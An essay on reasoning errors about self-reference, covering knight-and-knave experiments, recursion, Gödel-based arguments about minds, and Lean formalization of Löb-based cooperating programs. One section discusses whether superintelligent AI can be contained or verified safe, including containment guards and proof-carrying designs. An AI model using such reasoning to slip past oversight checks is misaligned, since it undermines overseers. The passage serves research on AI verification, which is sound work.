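In 1978, the logician Raymond Smullyan published a book of puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A visitor has to work out who is who from what the islanders say. *Mental Models, Model-theoretic Semantics, and the Psychosemantic Conception of Truth* (Elqayam, 2005) gives the example of an islander who says "Either I am a knave or my friend here is a knight."

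1. Suppose the speaker is a knave. Then the first half of the statement is true, so the whole statement is true.
2. Knaves never say anything true, so the speaker is a knight.
3. The statement is therefore true, but its first half is false.
4. So the second half is true, and the friend is a knight.

This is Curry's argument again. "Either I am a knave or X" amounts to "If I am telling the truth, then X", and the four steps work for any X. No paradox arises on the island because no islander could make the statement if X were false.

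Lance Rips gave knight-and-knave puzzles to students in 1989. He thought people solve them by applying formal rules in their heads, such as the rule that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". He added four rules about knights and knaves to a set of rules for ordinary logic, and predicted that puzzles that took more steps to solve would be harder. The students' errors and solution times broadly matched this prediction.

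Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne objected in 1990 that following every supposition to its end would overload a person's memory. They proposed that people imagine possible situations, called mental models, and look for shortcuts. One shortcut is to notice that two islanders who make the same statement must be of the same type. Johnson-Laird and Byrne reexamined Rips's data and found that puzzles with a shortcut were easier than puzzles that required the full chain of suppositions.

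The evidence didn't clearly favor either theory. Schroyens (1997), in *Meta-Propositional Reasoning About the Truth or Falsity of Propositions*, compared the two and judged that the strategies each had proposed were largely ad hoc additions. Byrne and Handley (1997), in *Reasoning strategies for suppositional deductions*, reported that people use one of the proposed shortcuts, reasoning backwards. Schroyens found little sign of this in a series of studies that controlled for weaknesses in earlier ones. But he also found that, contrary to Rips's theory, people don't always go through all the cases.

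People who don't go through all the cases may stop at the first answer that seems to work. In *Meta-Propositional Reasoning with Knight-Knave Problems*, Schroyens, Schaeken and d'Ydewalle (1996) suggested an answer to some participants before they started. Correct suggestions raised the number of correct conclusions and wrong ones lowered it, even after the suggestions were reworded to make participants less inclined simply to accept them. The researchers concluded that people try to confirm whatever answer they have in front of them. When participants were given two suggested answers instead of one, a wrong suggestion no longer reduced the number of correct conclusions. An earlier experiment by Byrne and Handley had found no such reduction from wrong suggestions, so the effect may not be very robust.

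People can miscount solutions by checking that a story is consistent and stopping there. They have found one solution but haven't shown that it is the only one.

### "I am a knight"

Neither a knight nor a knave can say "I am a knave", because a knight would be lying and a knave would be telling the truth. Either type can say "I am a knight". These statements correspond to "This sentence is not true" and "This sentence is true".

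Elqayam ran three experiments in which college and university students judged longer statements containing either "I am a knave" or "I am a knight". In the result she presents as typical, from about 140 participants, the students gave a definite "true" or "false" to 23% of the statements containing "I am a knave" and 50% of those containing "I am a knight". She concludes that people without training in logic notice the paradox in the first but treat the second as if it were simply true. According to mental model theory, people save effort by representing only the situations in which a statement is true, so they never consider that the speaker could be a knave who is lying about being a knight.

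I would state the conclusion more cautiously, since the students still gave no definite answer half of the time. But the experiments do show people assigning a value that the puzzle doesn't determine.

A preference for "true" doesn't explain what people predict about DUPOCs. Before anyone applies Löb's theorem, both answers to the DUPOC question seem consistent, just as they do for "I am a knight". If people had the same preference for the positive answer here, they would have correctly predicted cooperation, but nearly all of them predicted defection. This is probably because DUPOC has a default action and a proof search that might fail, so people first imagine the search failing and DUPOC defecting. In both cases, people settle too early on one of two answers that seem consistent, and the set-up of the problem seems to determine which one.

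### Statements about statements

A puzzle also becomes harder simply because its speakers talk about truthfulness. In Byrne, Handley and Johnson-Laird's *Reasoning from Suppositions* (1995), participants judged whether a supposition such as "Ann is telling the truth and Beth is telling a lie" was consistent with what the two women said. In some problems Ann said that she and Beth were both telling the truth, and in others that they both lived in Dublin. The problems about truthfulness were harder, and it made no difference whether the speakers always lied or only sometimes did.

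A second experiment used only statements about ordinary facts but varied the setting. Participants found it harder to reason from the assumption that the speakers were lying when the speakers were friends confiding in each other than when they were business rivals advertising products or computers printing their program characteristics. Some of the difficulty in puzzles about liars therefore comes from what people expect of friends and salesmen rather than from self-reference.

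*Illusions in modal reasoning* by Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird examines a related weakness with no self-reference at all. A typical problem lists three statements about a hand of cards, of which only one is true:

- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

When asked whether there could be an ace, most people say yes, because an ace fits the first statement. The correct answer is no, because an ace would also make the second statement true, and only one of the statements can be true. To see this, people have to track which statements are true as well as what they are about. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird found that people neglected the false statement even when a heading told them that one of two statements was true and the other false.

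These puzzles give some insight into why people mix levels, because they show how easily people lose track of statements about statements. But they don't involve a formal system, so they can't test the mistake that matters for Löb's theorem. Each statement in them is true or false, and nobody has to distinguish a true statement from a provable one. People who expect PA to prove that its own proofs are sound usually know that PA is a formal system, but they are wrong about what it can prove.

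### Beginners and recursion

In programming, a function is recursive if it calls itself. These two Python functions differ only in the order of their last two lines.

```python
def down(n):
    if n > 0:
        print(n)
        down(n - 1)

def up(n):
    if n > 0:
        up(n - 1)
        print(n)
```

`down(3)` prints 3, 2, 1, and `up(3)` prints 1, 2, 3. Each call starts a new copy of the function, and the old copy pauses until the new one finishes. In `up(3)`, the copies for 3, 2 and 1 all pause until the copy for 0 finishes. They then print their numbers in the reverse of the order in which they started.

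Hank Kahney tested how people understand this in *What Do Novice Programmers Know about Recursion?* (1983). He showed beginners and experienced programmers some short programs and asked which would do a given job. One program called itself at the end, like `down`, while another still had work to do after the call, like `up`. Both did the job. Kahney concluded that most beginners think of recursion as a loop, in which the program jumps back to its first line with a new value, while experienced programmers think of it as copies of the program. Someone who imagines a loop gets `down` right by luck but expects `up` to print nothing, because the program would always jump back before reaching the print line.

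In a study published in 2003, Tina Götschi, Ian Sanders and Vashti Galpin looked for the same pictures in the written work of students at the University of the Witwatersrand over three years. The copies picture, which is correct, was among the most common, but so was the loop. Other students followed the calls correctly to the last one and then stopped, forgetting that the waiting copies still had to finish.

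These students have trouble imagining a program that uses itself, but their mistake differs from the one people make about quines. The students picture recursion as a loop, so they imagine too few copies of the program, whereas people confused by quines imagine infinitely many. Research on recursion therefore doesn't explain why people believe that a self-description must go on forever.

Training in recursion may also lead people to misjudge self-reference. Programming courses teach that a function can safely call itself if each call gets a smaller input, so a good student faced with a circular definition looks for the smaller case. Critch and colleagues warn that two CUPODs offer no smaller case, and people who learned recursion well may be the most likely to look for one.

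### How many steps people think ahead

Some economists use a number-guessing game to measure how far people carry the thought "I think that you think that I think". Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others all work that out and pick 33, the best guess is about 22. If they go one step further and pick 22, it is about 15. The fixed point is 0, the only number that equals two thirds of itself.

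In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Rosemarie Nagel had groups of 15 to 18 people play this game. The average first guess was about 37, and many guesses were near 33 or 22. When the target was half the average instead of two thirds, the average first guess was about 27. Over four rounds, with the results announced after each, the guesses fell towards 0 but didn't reach it.

Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong turned this into a general model in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004). Players who take no steps choose at random. Every other player assumes the others all take fewer steps than they do, and picks the best reply to that mixture. Across many games, an average of about 1.5 steps fitted the choices well. For the guessing game, this average gives the following numbers.

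| Steps | What the player assumes about the others | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | anything, 50 on average |
| 1 | all take 0 steps | 33 |
| 2 | 40% take 0 steps and 60% take 1 | 27 |
| 3 | 28% take 0 steps, 41% take 1 and 31% take 2 | 24 |

Stopping after a step or two of reasoning does not adequately explain why people misjudge self-reference, partly because stopping early was not a mistake in Nagel's game. The average was 37, so the winning number was about 25, and a player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to one who had taken two steps.

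The other problem is that more steps don't help with DUPOC. Suppose I start from the thought that the other program defects.

1. If it defects, there is no sound proof that it cooperates, so my program defects.
2. The other program is a copy of mine, so it defects for the same reason.
3. That was my starting point, and the next round of reasoning will end there too.

A person could repeat this a thousand times and still predict defection. Löb's theorem resolves the problem because it applies to the whole circular condition at once. The reasoning takes very few steps for someone who knows the theorem, but thinking further ahead can't make up for not knowing it.

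The guessing game partly illustrates how people treat a changing part of a system as fixed. In Camerer, Ho and Chong's model, each player calculates a reply to fixed assumptions about the others, without asking what happens if they are making the same calculation. People who apply an ordinary scoring rule to an influential forecast also treat the outcome as fixed. But the forecaster's own announcement changes the outcome, whereas a player in the guessing game has little effect on the average. In a group of 15, a player has to raise their own guess by 15 to raise the average by one.

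None of these experiments comes close to testing the mistake of inspecting only one layer. People who trusted clean source code were relying on a reasonable belief about how compilers work, and were not confused by a circular puzzle. Thompson built a compiler for which that belief was false.

### Does training help?

Critch and colleagues gave their DUPOC survey to graduate students and faculty, and the people who published inconsistent logics were among the best logicians of their time. This is weaker evidence that training doesn't help than it seems. Hardly anyone without training writes a formal system, so nearly all the failed ones come from experts, no matter how careful experts are. The survey had no untrained group for comparison.

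Byrne and Handley found that with practice, people became faster and more accurate at puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, even without being told whether their answers were right. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird reduced errors in their problems with a simple instruction to check each conclusion against the rule that only one statement was true. This result and the finding that two suggested answers do less harm than one suggest that an easy way to guard against miscounting is to write down the rival account and check it just as carefully.

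Whether such gains carry over to new subjects is less clear. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, compared students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved reasoning about statistics and flawed studies, while training in chemistry had no effect on any kind of reasoning they tested. People apparently get better at the kinds of reasoning they practise in their field. None of the problems was about self-reference, but if the pattern holds, a computer science degree may not help much with questions about provability, which most computer scientists seldom meet after one course. I expect logicians who use Löb's theorem every week to do much better than 5% on the DUPOC question.

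The number-guessing game shows a similar difference between groups. Game theorists guessed about 19 on average, while a group of chief executives guessed about 38 in a nearly identical game. The theorists knew that the fixed point was 0, but they also knew who else was playing, so their lower guesses reflect different opponents as well as better reasoning.

Experts who work on self-reference rarely get the quick correction that makes practice effective in other fields. Players in Nagel's game found out within minutes if they had guessed wrong. Frege waited nine years for Russell's letter, and Martin-Löf's own written proof seemed to confirm his mistake. Johnson-Laird's review *Deductive Reasoning* (1999) argues that ordinary people have a little logical competence and need it to acquire expertise. This seems right and would explain why experts can follow the correct argument about DUPOC as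 soon as they see it, even though their first guess was wrong.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Scholz (2025), in *Exploring the Limitations of LLMs Logical Reasoning Capabilities Using Knights and Knaves*, tested three language models on automatically generated puzzles. The generator set the number of islanders and how many of them each statement mentioned. It also varied the names, the places and the words for the two types of islander, so that a model couldn't just recall a published solution. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worst, and its accuracy fell by half between the simplest and the most complex puzzles. OpenAI's o1-mini and o4-mini, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better and lost only a little accuracy as the puzzles grew. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

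The decline with puzzle size suggests that Gemini 1.5 Pro had trouble keeping track of which combinations of knights and knaves it had ruled out. Each combination is easy to check, but ten islanders allow 1,024 of them. Writing down the steps helps both people and models keep track.

Accuracy on such puzzles reveals little about the five kinds of mistake. Scholz describes a natural method for solving them: assume a type for the first speaker, follow the consequences, and accept the result if every islander gets a type without a contradiction. This works when a puzzle has exactly one solution. But if an islander says only "I am a knight", the method would return "knight" or "knave", whichever it tried first, without revealing that both work. Testing a model on puzzles with no solution or several would show whether it miscounts as Elqayam's students did.

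Asking a model what two DUPOCs do isn't a good test either, because the answer has been in print since 2016. A model that predicts cooperation may have worked it out or may remember it, and renaming the programs, as Scholz renamed the islanders, might not hide such a distinctive question. A better test would use new programs whose behaviour somebody has proved but not published. It would include some for which the popular guess is correct, because otherwise a model could score well just by learning that the surprising answer is usually right.

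In one encouraging case from real research, an AI model found the gap in Critch's published proof of the bounded Löb's theorem. This took more than recalling the published proof, since that proof contained the error, but one success doesn't establish how often models reason correctly about provability.

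## What stating a claim formally catches and misses

The simplest safeguard against mistakes about self-reference is to state the claim formally, which means defining each term, listing every assumption, and specifying what each "every" and "some" covers and in which order they come. People have used the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that minds aren't machines, that nobody can make advanced AI safe, and that the universe isn't a simulation. The theorems are correct, but none of these conclusions follows from them, and stating the arguments formally shows where each one fails.

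### Does Gödel's theorem show that minds are not machines?

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas thought so, and in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) he reported that almost every mathematical logician he had asked "confessed to similar thoughts". His argument has four steps.

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows definite rules, so its output is the set of theorems of some formal system S.
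2. If S is consistent, it doesn't prove its own Gödel sentence G, so the machine never produces G.
3. We can see that G is true.
4. So we can do something that the machine can't, and the same goes for any other machine.

Giving the machine G as an extra axiom doesn't help, because that makes it a different machine with a different Gödel sentence.

The gap is in line 3. Gödel proved only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true. PA can prove this conditional about itself, so a machine that reasons in PA can prove it as well as we can. To assert G itself, we have to know that S is consistent. If S is supposed to describe our own reasoning, we have to know that we are consistent.

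The philosopher Hilary Putnam had put this objection to Lucas in conversation. Lucas answered that our contradictions are mistakes, not policies, that we withdraw them when we notice them, and that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But someone who withdraws every contradiction they notice may still hold one they haven't noticed, as Frege did for nine years, and assuming that we are consistent is different from knowing it.

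The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes C. H. Whiteley's reply to Lucas, which uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it. If one sentence that a machine can't produce proves that minds are not machines, Whiteley's sentence should prove that other people's minds differ in kind from Lucas's.

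### Knowing that you are a machine, but not which one

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, put the argument into a formal system called EAT. The system describes an idealized mind that knows every logical truth, draws every consequence of what it knows, is never wrong, and knows what it knows. These assumptions are deliberately generous to Lucas. They allow three claims that are easy to confuse in English:

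- Some machine produces exactly the arithmetical sentences that the mind can prove.
- The mind knows that some machine does this.
- There is a particular machine, and the mind knows that this machine does it.

The last claim leads to a contradiction. The mind would know that everything the machine produces is true, so it would know that the machine is consistent and could then prove the Gödel sentence that the machine can't produce. But William Reinhardt proved that EAT is consistent with the claim that some machine matches the mind, and Timothy Carlson later proved that EAT is also consistent with the mind knowing this. A mind could therefore know that it is equivalent to a machine, as long as it doesn't know which one, just as a person can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which. Lucas needed to refute the claim that some machine matches the mind, but his argument refutes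 only the claim about a particular, known machine.

A defender of Lucas could say that an idealized mind can always work out whether a given machine is consistent. Koellner answers with the example of PA plus the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. This system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was. Even settling the hypothesis would show whether only this one system is consistent. No machine can correctly decide consistency for every system, so anyone who says the mind can do so has already assumed that it isn't a machine.

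Gödel himself concluded only that either no machine matches the mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical truths the mind can never prove. EAT does prove this weaker claim. Gödel believed that no machine matches the mind but didn't claim to have shown it.

The physicist Roger Penrose published a subtler argument in 1994. It begins by supposing that a system F captures my mathematical reasoning.

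1. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the added assumption that I am F.
2. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
3. But under the supposition I reason exactly as F′ does, and F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so no such F exists.

The philosopher David Chalmers thought the weakest point in Penrose's argument was the claim that I know my reasoning is sound, a stronger version of the premise Lucas needed. Penrose replied that only the conclusions mathematicians regard as "unassailable" have to be sound, but critics found that word too vague. The argument also applies "true" and "provable" to sentences that contain those same words, which EAT doesn't allow. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) therefore built a system that does allow it. Penrose's argument is invalid in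 that system, which can't settle either half of Gödel's alternative. These results show only that the arguments don't rule out the mind being a machine.

### "No AI can be verified safe"

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could decide such a property, and let A be a program that has it and B one that doesn't. The recursion theorem lets us write a program that obtains its own text, runs the checker on it, and then behaves like B if the checker outputs "yes" and like A if it outputs "no". The checker is wrong about this program in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

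In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this to AI far more capable than any human. They concluded that containing such an AI is "in principle, impossible", and the press took up the claim when the journal version appeared in 2021. The proof uses a program that runs some other program T and then carries out an instruction called HarmHumans(), so it harms people if and only if T halts. A method that could decide whether any given program is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

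That proof is correct, but "no AI can be verified safe" is a different statement. Here are the two side by side:

- No single method gives the right answer for every program.
- There are programs, including every superintelligent one, for which no method gives the right answer.

Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it is dangerous, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which is obviously harmless. It compares the mistake of thinking no program can be proved safe to concluding that nobody can prove Pythagoras' theorem because no procedure can settle every mathematical question.

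Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated undecidability with an example that has since been partly resolved. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols as possible, for its number of states, before it halts. No program can recognize busy beavers in general. The journal version of the paper reported that nobody knew whether the best five-state machine then found, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver, and that about 40 other machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved them all and proved that no five-state machine that halts runs for longer, though the general problem remains undecidable.

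Alfonseca and colleagues extend a result about programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it must be able to run any program. CSER replies that designers could build a superintelligence not to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to work on for reasons. Alfonseca and colleagues rejected the idea of restricting the AI because they thought problems such as epidemics and poverty require an unrestricted system. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that no theorem supports.

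Designers also don't need a checker that is always right. A checker that demands a sound proof of harmlessness makes mistakes only by rejecting harmless programs, much as a gate that accepts only updates it can prove to be improvements makes mistakes only by rejecting good updates. Designers therefore have to write programs that the checker can verify as harmless.

The only harmful act in the formal model is the instruction HarmHumans(), so a guard could prevent all harm by running the program one step at a time and stopping it just before that instruction. The guard wouldn't need to predict anything. Real harmful acts aren't labeled, which is a large part of why containment is hard in practice, but that difficulty has nothing to do with the halting problem.

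### "The universe can't be a simulation"

In 2025 the physicist Mir Faizal and co-authors argued that Gödel's theorem rules out a simulated universe. In outline, they held that a complete theory of physics would be a formal system, that any such system leaves some truths unproved, and that no algorithm can reach these truths. They concluded that a simulation, being an algorithm, couldn't reproduce our universe.

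The obvious objection is that a simulation only has to calculate what happens next, without proving anything about the world it simulates. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule about their neighbours. No program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, and every sound formal system leaves some truths about these patterns unproved. Yet any laptop can run the Game of Life, which would be impossible if the argument were valid. The argument mixes levels, as does the expectation that PA can prove its own soundness. Here the confusion is between what happens in a system and what someone can prove about it. The universe could still be impossible to simulate for some other reason.

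### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Even when a proof is complete, its definitions can cause misunderstanding. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They define these terms as follows.

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know".
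- A group of people *trusts* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at *human level* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Let A be an AI system that examines programs and may declare that a program halts on every input. The proof uses this program:

```
Godel_program, reading a program P and a text T:
    if T records A examining P and declaring that it always halts:
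        run P on the input (P, T), and output something different
    otherwise: stop
```

1. Suppose A is accurate. If T records A declaring that P always halts, then P does always halt, so running it comes to an end. Otherwise the program stops at once. So Godel_program always halts.
2. Suppose A declared this about Godel_program itself, and let T be the record. Given its own text and T, Godel_program would have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. So an accurate A never declares that Godel_program always halts.

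People who trust A can therefore prove in a few lines that Godel_program always halts, while A can't say so.

These people's proof begins with "Suppose A is accurate". A capable system could follow the same steps and reach the same conditional conclusion. People can drop the "suppose" only because trusting A is defined as assuming that it is accurate, and under the theorem, a proof from that assumption counts as a provably correct solution. If two mathematicians reason equally well but only one trusts A, only that one counts as having solved the problem.

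"Human-level" is also stricter than it sounds, because a system falls short if it fails on a single problem, even one about its own answers. Suppose a program imitated a careful mathematician perfectly, and the mathematician's colleagues trusted it. The theorem would apply to that program too, so it wouldn't count as human-level even though it reasoned exactly as a human does.

Panigrahy and Sharan say that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of problems, and they don't claim that people reason better than machines in general. They are more careful than Lucas because they openly state, as a definition, the premise he had trouble defending. Anyone who reads only the conclusion and takes "trusted" and "human-level" in their everyday senses will think it means much more than it does.

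The result still holds when running time is limited or accuracy is imperfect. For any number of steps N, there is a program that we can prove, in a short proof that relies on trusting A, doesn't halt within N steps. A itself has to run for almost N steps before it can give that answer. In another version, A can give probabilities that are off by up to 0.25. Even then, there is a program that halts at least 99% of the time but for which A always answers "don't know".

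### A precise model of the wrong thing

A formal model can also be precise about a question other than the one people care about. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks whether an AI system can verify that it has correctly understood the rules it must follow. In the model, each ambiguous word has two meanings, and constraints exclude some combinations. For example, "helpful" could mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests, and "privacy" could mean not sharing conversations or not recording them. Doing whatever users ask requires a record of the conversation, so that meaning of "helpful" can't be combined with not recording. The formal question is whether any of the 2ⁿ combinations for n words satisfies all the constraints.

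Young proves that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large family of puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. He concludes that an AI that quickly answers questions involving complex rules can't be fully checking its understanding, and that training methods based on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitutional AI, can only approximate such a check.

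The proof is correct, but the model doesn't fit the question very well. Finding a consistent interpretation is hard, but checking one the system already has is easy, since it only has to go through the constraints one by one. Young uses this fact in the proof. An AI could also settle on meanings that satisfy every constraint and still misunderstand what the people who wrote the rules meant. And NP-completeness describes the worst cases as the problem grows, so it doesn't show that a particular document with a few dozen ambiguous words is hard to check. Young acknowledges that the model leaves out most of the complexity of natural language, but expects realistic cases to be harder still.

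### When the formalism is at fault

Some people who work with provability logic think that many of its strange results come from poor choices in the formalism, and that it is often a mistake to reject a strong intuition because a formal result contradicts it. One of their examples is □φ, which means that φ has a proof of any length, including proofs far too long for anyone to write down. If PA is consistent, it can't prove that 0 = 1 has no proof. But for any particular length, it can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof up to that length, by checking every proof that short. On this view, the intuition that a reasoner can trust its own proofs is about proofs of realistic length, and is roughly right.

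The agent that took $5 instead of $10 is a clearer case. Everyone's intuition that it should take the $10 was right. The designer had used the logician's "if" to express what *would* happen if the agent took an action, but that "if" makes any such statement true when the agent doesn't take the action. By contrast, the people who predicted that two DUPOCs would defect were predicting the behavior of two exactly specified programs, so their intuition couldn't have been mistranslated into a formal claim. When a theorem and an intuition disagree, it therefore helps to ask whether they are about the same thing.

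Sometimes it isn't clear whether the intuition or the formalism is at fault. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz considers the sentence D, which is equivalent to "I do not know D". We can derive a contradiction from D by assuming that whatever I know is true, and that I come to know a sentence by following a proof of it from premises I know. The easiest way out is to give up the second assumption, but Lucas relies on it when he argues that we can see that G is true. Schwarz suspects that our concept of mathematical knowledge is slightly inconsistent, and concludes that no serious philosophical argument should rest on it.

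A reader replied to Schwarz by replacing "I know this sentence" with "this sentence is true and the sky is blue". With ordinary assumptions about truth, the same steps prove that the sky isn't blue, so the problem may come from the concept of truth rather than from knowledge. Schwarz agreed that this makes the paradox about knowledge less surprising. Koellner avoids the paradox in EAT by applying "the mind knows" directly to sentences instead of to their code numbers, so the diagonal lemma can't produce D. The system stays consistent because it leaves out some sentences that people seem able to understand.

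### Formal models as a guide to real AI

Alignment researchers disagree about how much such models reveal about real systems. Researchers at MIRI have defended idealized models by arguing that someone who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power doesn't yet understand it. The procrastination paradox supports this argument, since it exposed a flaw in a design that sounds reasonable in ordinary language. Critics such as Steinhardt think an obstacle in the model may not arise for systems that reason differently.

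A related dispute is whether AI systems should come with proofs of safety. Supporters give the same answer to the halting problem as CSER. They argue that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable, and that an untrusted AI could be required to supply a proof with every design it produces.

Sceptics accept this for properties that an engineer can write down, such as "the program never runs these two motors in opposite directions at once". They doubt that anyone can write down "harmless". A program might send a series of ordinary requests to an online database and trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system that the program could affect, and living things are much harder to describe than databases.

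Some supporters have the narrower goal of proving that our own computers and networks resist attack, for example that they never leak a secret key. Engineers can already state such properties precisely. But the proofs would protect only the systems they cover, and they wouldn't apply to equipment that an AI built for itself elsewhere.

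## What machine-checked proof catches and misses

A precisely stated claim can still have a faulty proof. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019), published in a logic journal, gave a proof of the bounded version of Löb's theorem that explains why two DUPOCs cooperate. The proof had a gap, which came to light only in July 2026. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle guard against gaps by checking every step mechanically.

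### How a proof assistant works

Ordinary papers leave out steps for readers to fill in. A proof assistant doesn't allow this. The user writes definitions, statements and proofs in a language like a programming language. Here is a small example in Lean.

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_two : double 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The first line defines a function on the natural numbers. The second states that doubling 2 gives 4. The proof is `rfl`, which makes Lean compute both sides and check that they are equal.

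For harder theorems, users rely on commands called tactics, which search for missing steps. Lean expands the result into a complete proof in a very basic language and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against a fixed list of rules. The kernel rejects the proof if it contains a mistake, so nobody has to trust the tactic, person or AI model that wrote it.

A machine-checked proof still relies on a trusted base of things that have to be right. People have to check that the definitions and the theorem statement match what the author meant, because the kernel can't check this. They also have to accept the axioms, and most work in Lean uses three standard ones. The kernel itself has to work correctly on the computer that runs it. A user can write `sorry` in place of a proof, but Lean then lists an extra axiom for every theorem that depends on the missing proof.

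### The gap that an AI model found by reading

In July 2026, the mathematician Lionel Levine was collecting open problems in AI safety for other mathematicians. Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of candidates in one night, and Levine asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check that they were well posed and open. One problem was to determine how much longer the proof of Löb's conclusion can be than the proof of its hypothesis. While checking it, Sol found the gap in Critch's proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July.

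According to Levine, the theorem requires "internal domination". Critch and colleagues assumed in their 2022 version that f(k), the limit on proof length, eventually exceeds some multiple of the logarithm of k. "Internal" presumably means that a condition of this kind must be provable in the proof system S, not just true.

The difference matters for some functions. Let f(k) be k if no number up to k codes a contradiction in S, and 0 otherwise. If S is consistent, f(k) equals k for every k, so f outgrows the logarithm. But S can't prove that f outgrows the logarithm, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. If this reading of the correction is right, the published proof mixed levels by using a true fact about S as if S had proved it.

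DUPOC's limit is k, and PA can easily prove that k outgrows any multiple of its logarithm, so the gap gave little reason to doubt that two DUPOCs cooperate. Levine still lists checking the requirement for a specific proof system as an open task.

Sol found the gap by reading the proof as a careful referee would, without a proof assistant. A proof assistant would have exposed the gap earlier, because its kernel would have rejected the proof until somebody supplied the missing step.

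### What it took to build the theory in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues built the theory of DUPOC and similar programs in about 159,000 lines of Lean, with some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They designed the definitions, statements and structure themselves, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The work took about two months. The finished version contains no `sorry` and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

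A sceptical reader doesn't have to read all 159,000 lines, because the results rest on ten definitions. These specify, among other things, the axioms of S, the length of a proof, the meaning of □ₖ, how programs are encoded as numbers, and what a program plays against a given opponent. The definitions use Foundation, an existing Lean library for logic, so its formalization of arithmetic and proof has to be right too.

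Most of the code proves a step that textbooks often pass over quickly. In four days and 23,000 lines, the team proved that two DUPOCs cooperate, assuming that S can verify its own proofs without making them enormously longer. This assumption is a version of Fact 3 from the proof of Löb's theorem that also tracks proof lengths. Proving it took another 96,000 lines, about 60% of the total.

The Lean proof establishes a version of the theorem for one system, which Levine calls a "bespoke proof calculus", but it doesn't fix the 2019 argument as printed.

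### An easy exercise with the wrong answer

The formalization project also exposed an error that nobody had reported in the four years since publication. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent").

```
DIMCID(k), reading an opponent X:
    search all texts of up to k characters for a proof
        that if DIMCID(k) cooperates with X, then X defects
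    if the search finds one: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

In their Example 5.3(a), marked "easy", they ask what happens when DIMCID plays CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates. A footnote gives the answer as mutual cooperation. The reasoning is probably that CooperateBot never defects, so "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" looks false. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so DIMCID would find no proof and cooperate.

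But the logician's "if" makes that statement true whenever DIMCID doesn't cooperate. Both outcomes are again consistent. If DIMCID cooperates, the statement is false and has no proof, so DIMCID cooperates. If DIMCID defects, the statement is true and may have a proof, which would make DIMCID defect.

In an appendix, Duclaux and colleagues use Löb's theorem to decide between them. Let *p* be "DIMCID defects" and *q* be "the opponent defects". DIMCID looks for the statement "if not *p*, then *q*", which is equivalent to "*p* or *q*".

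1. *p* ↔ □(*p* or *q*), from DIMCID's code.
2. □*p* → □(*p* or *q*), because a proof of *p* needs only one more step to become a proof of "*p* or *q*".
3. □*p* → *p*, from lines 1 and 2.
4. *p*, by Löb's theorem.

The argument never uses *q*, so it works for every opponent. With a large enough search limit, DIMCID defects against everyone, including CooperateBot, so its elaborate condition produces the same behavior as DefectBot. DUPOC and DIMCID therefore defect against each other, which settles a case Critch and colleagues had left open.

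The published answer is correct for a very small limit, because DIMCID then finds no proofs. But according to the same footnote, DIMCID and DefectBot both defect, which requires a limit large enough to find at least a short proof. The theorem that follows is explicitly about large k.

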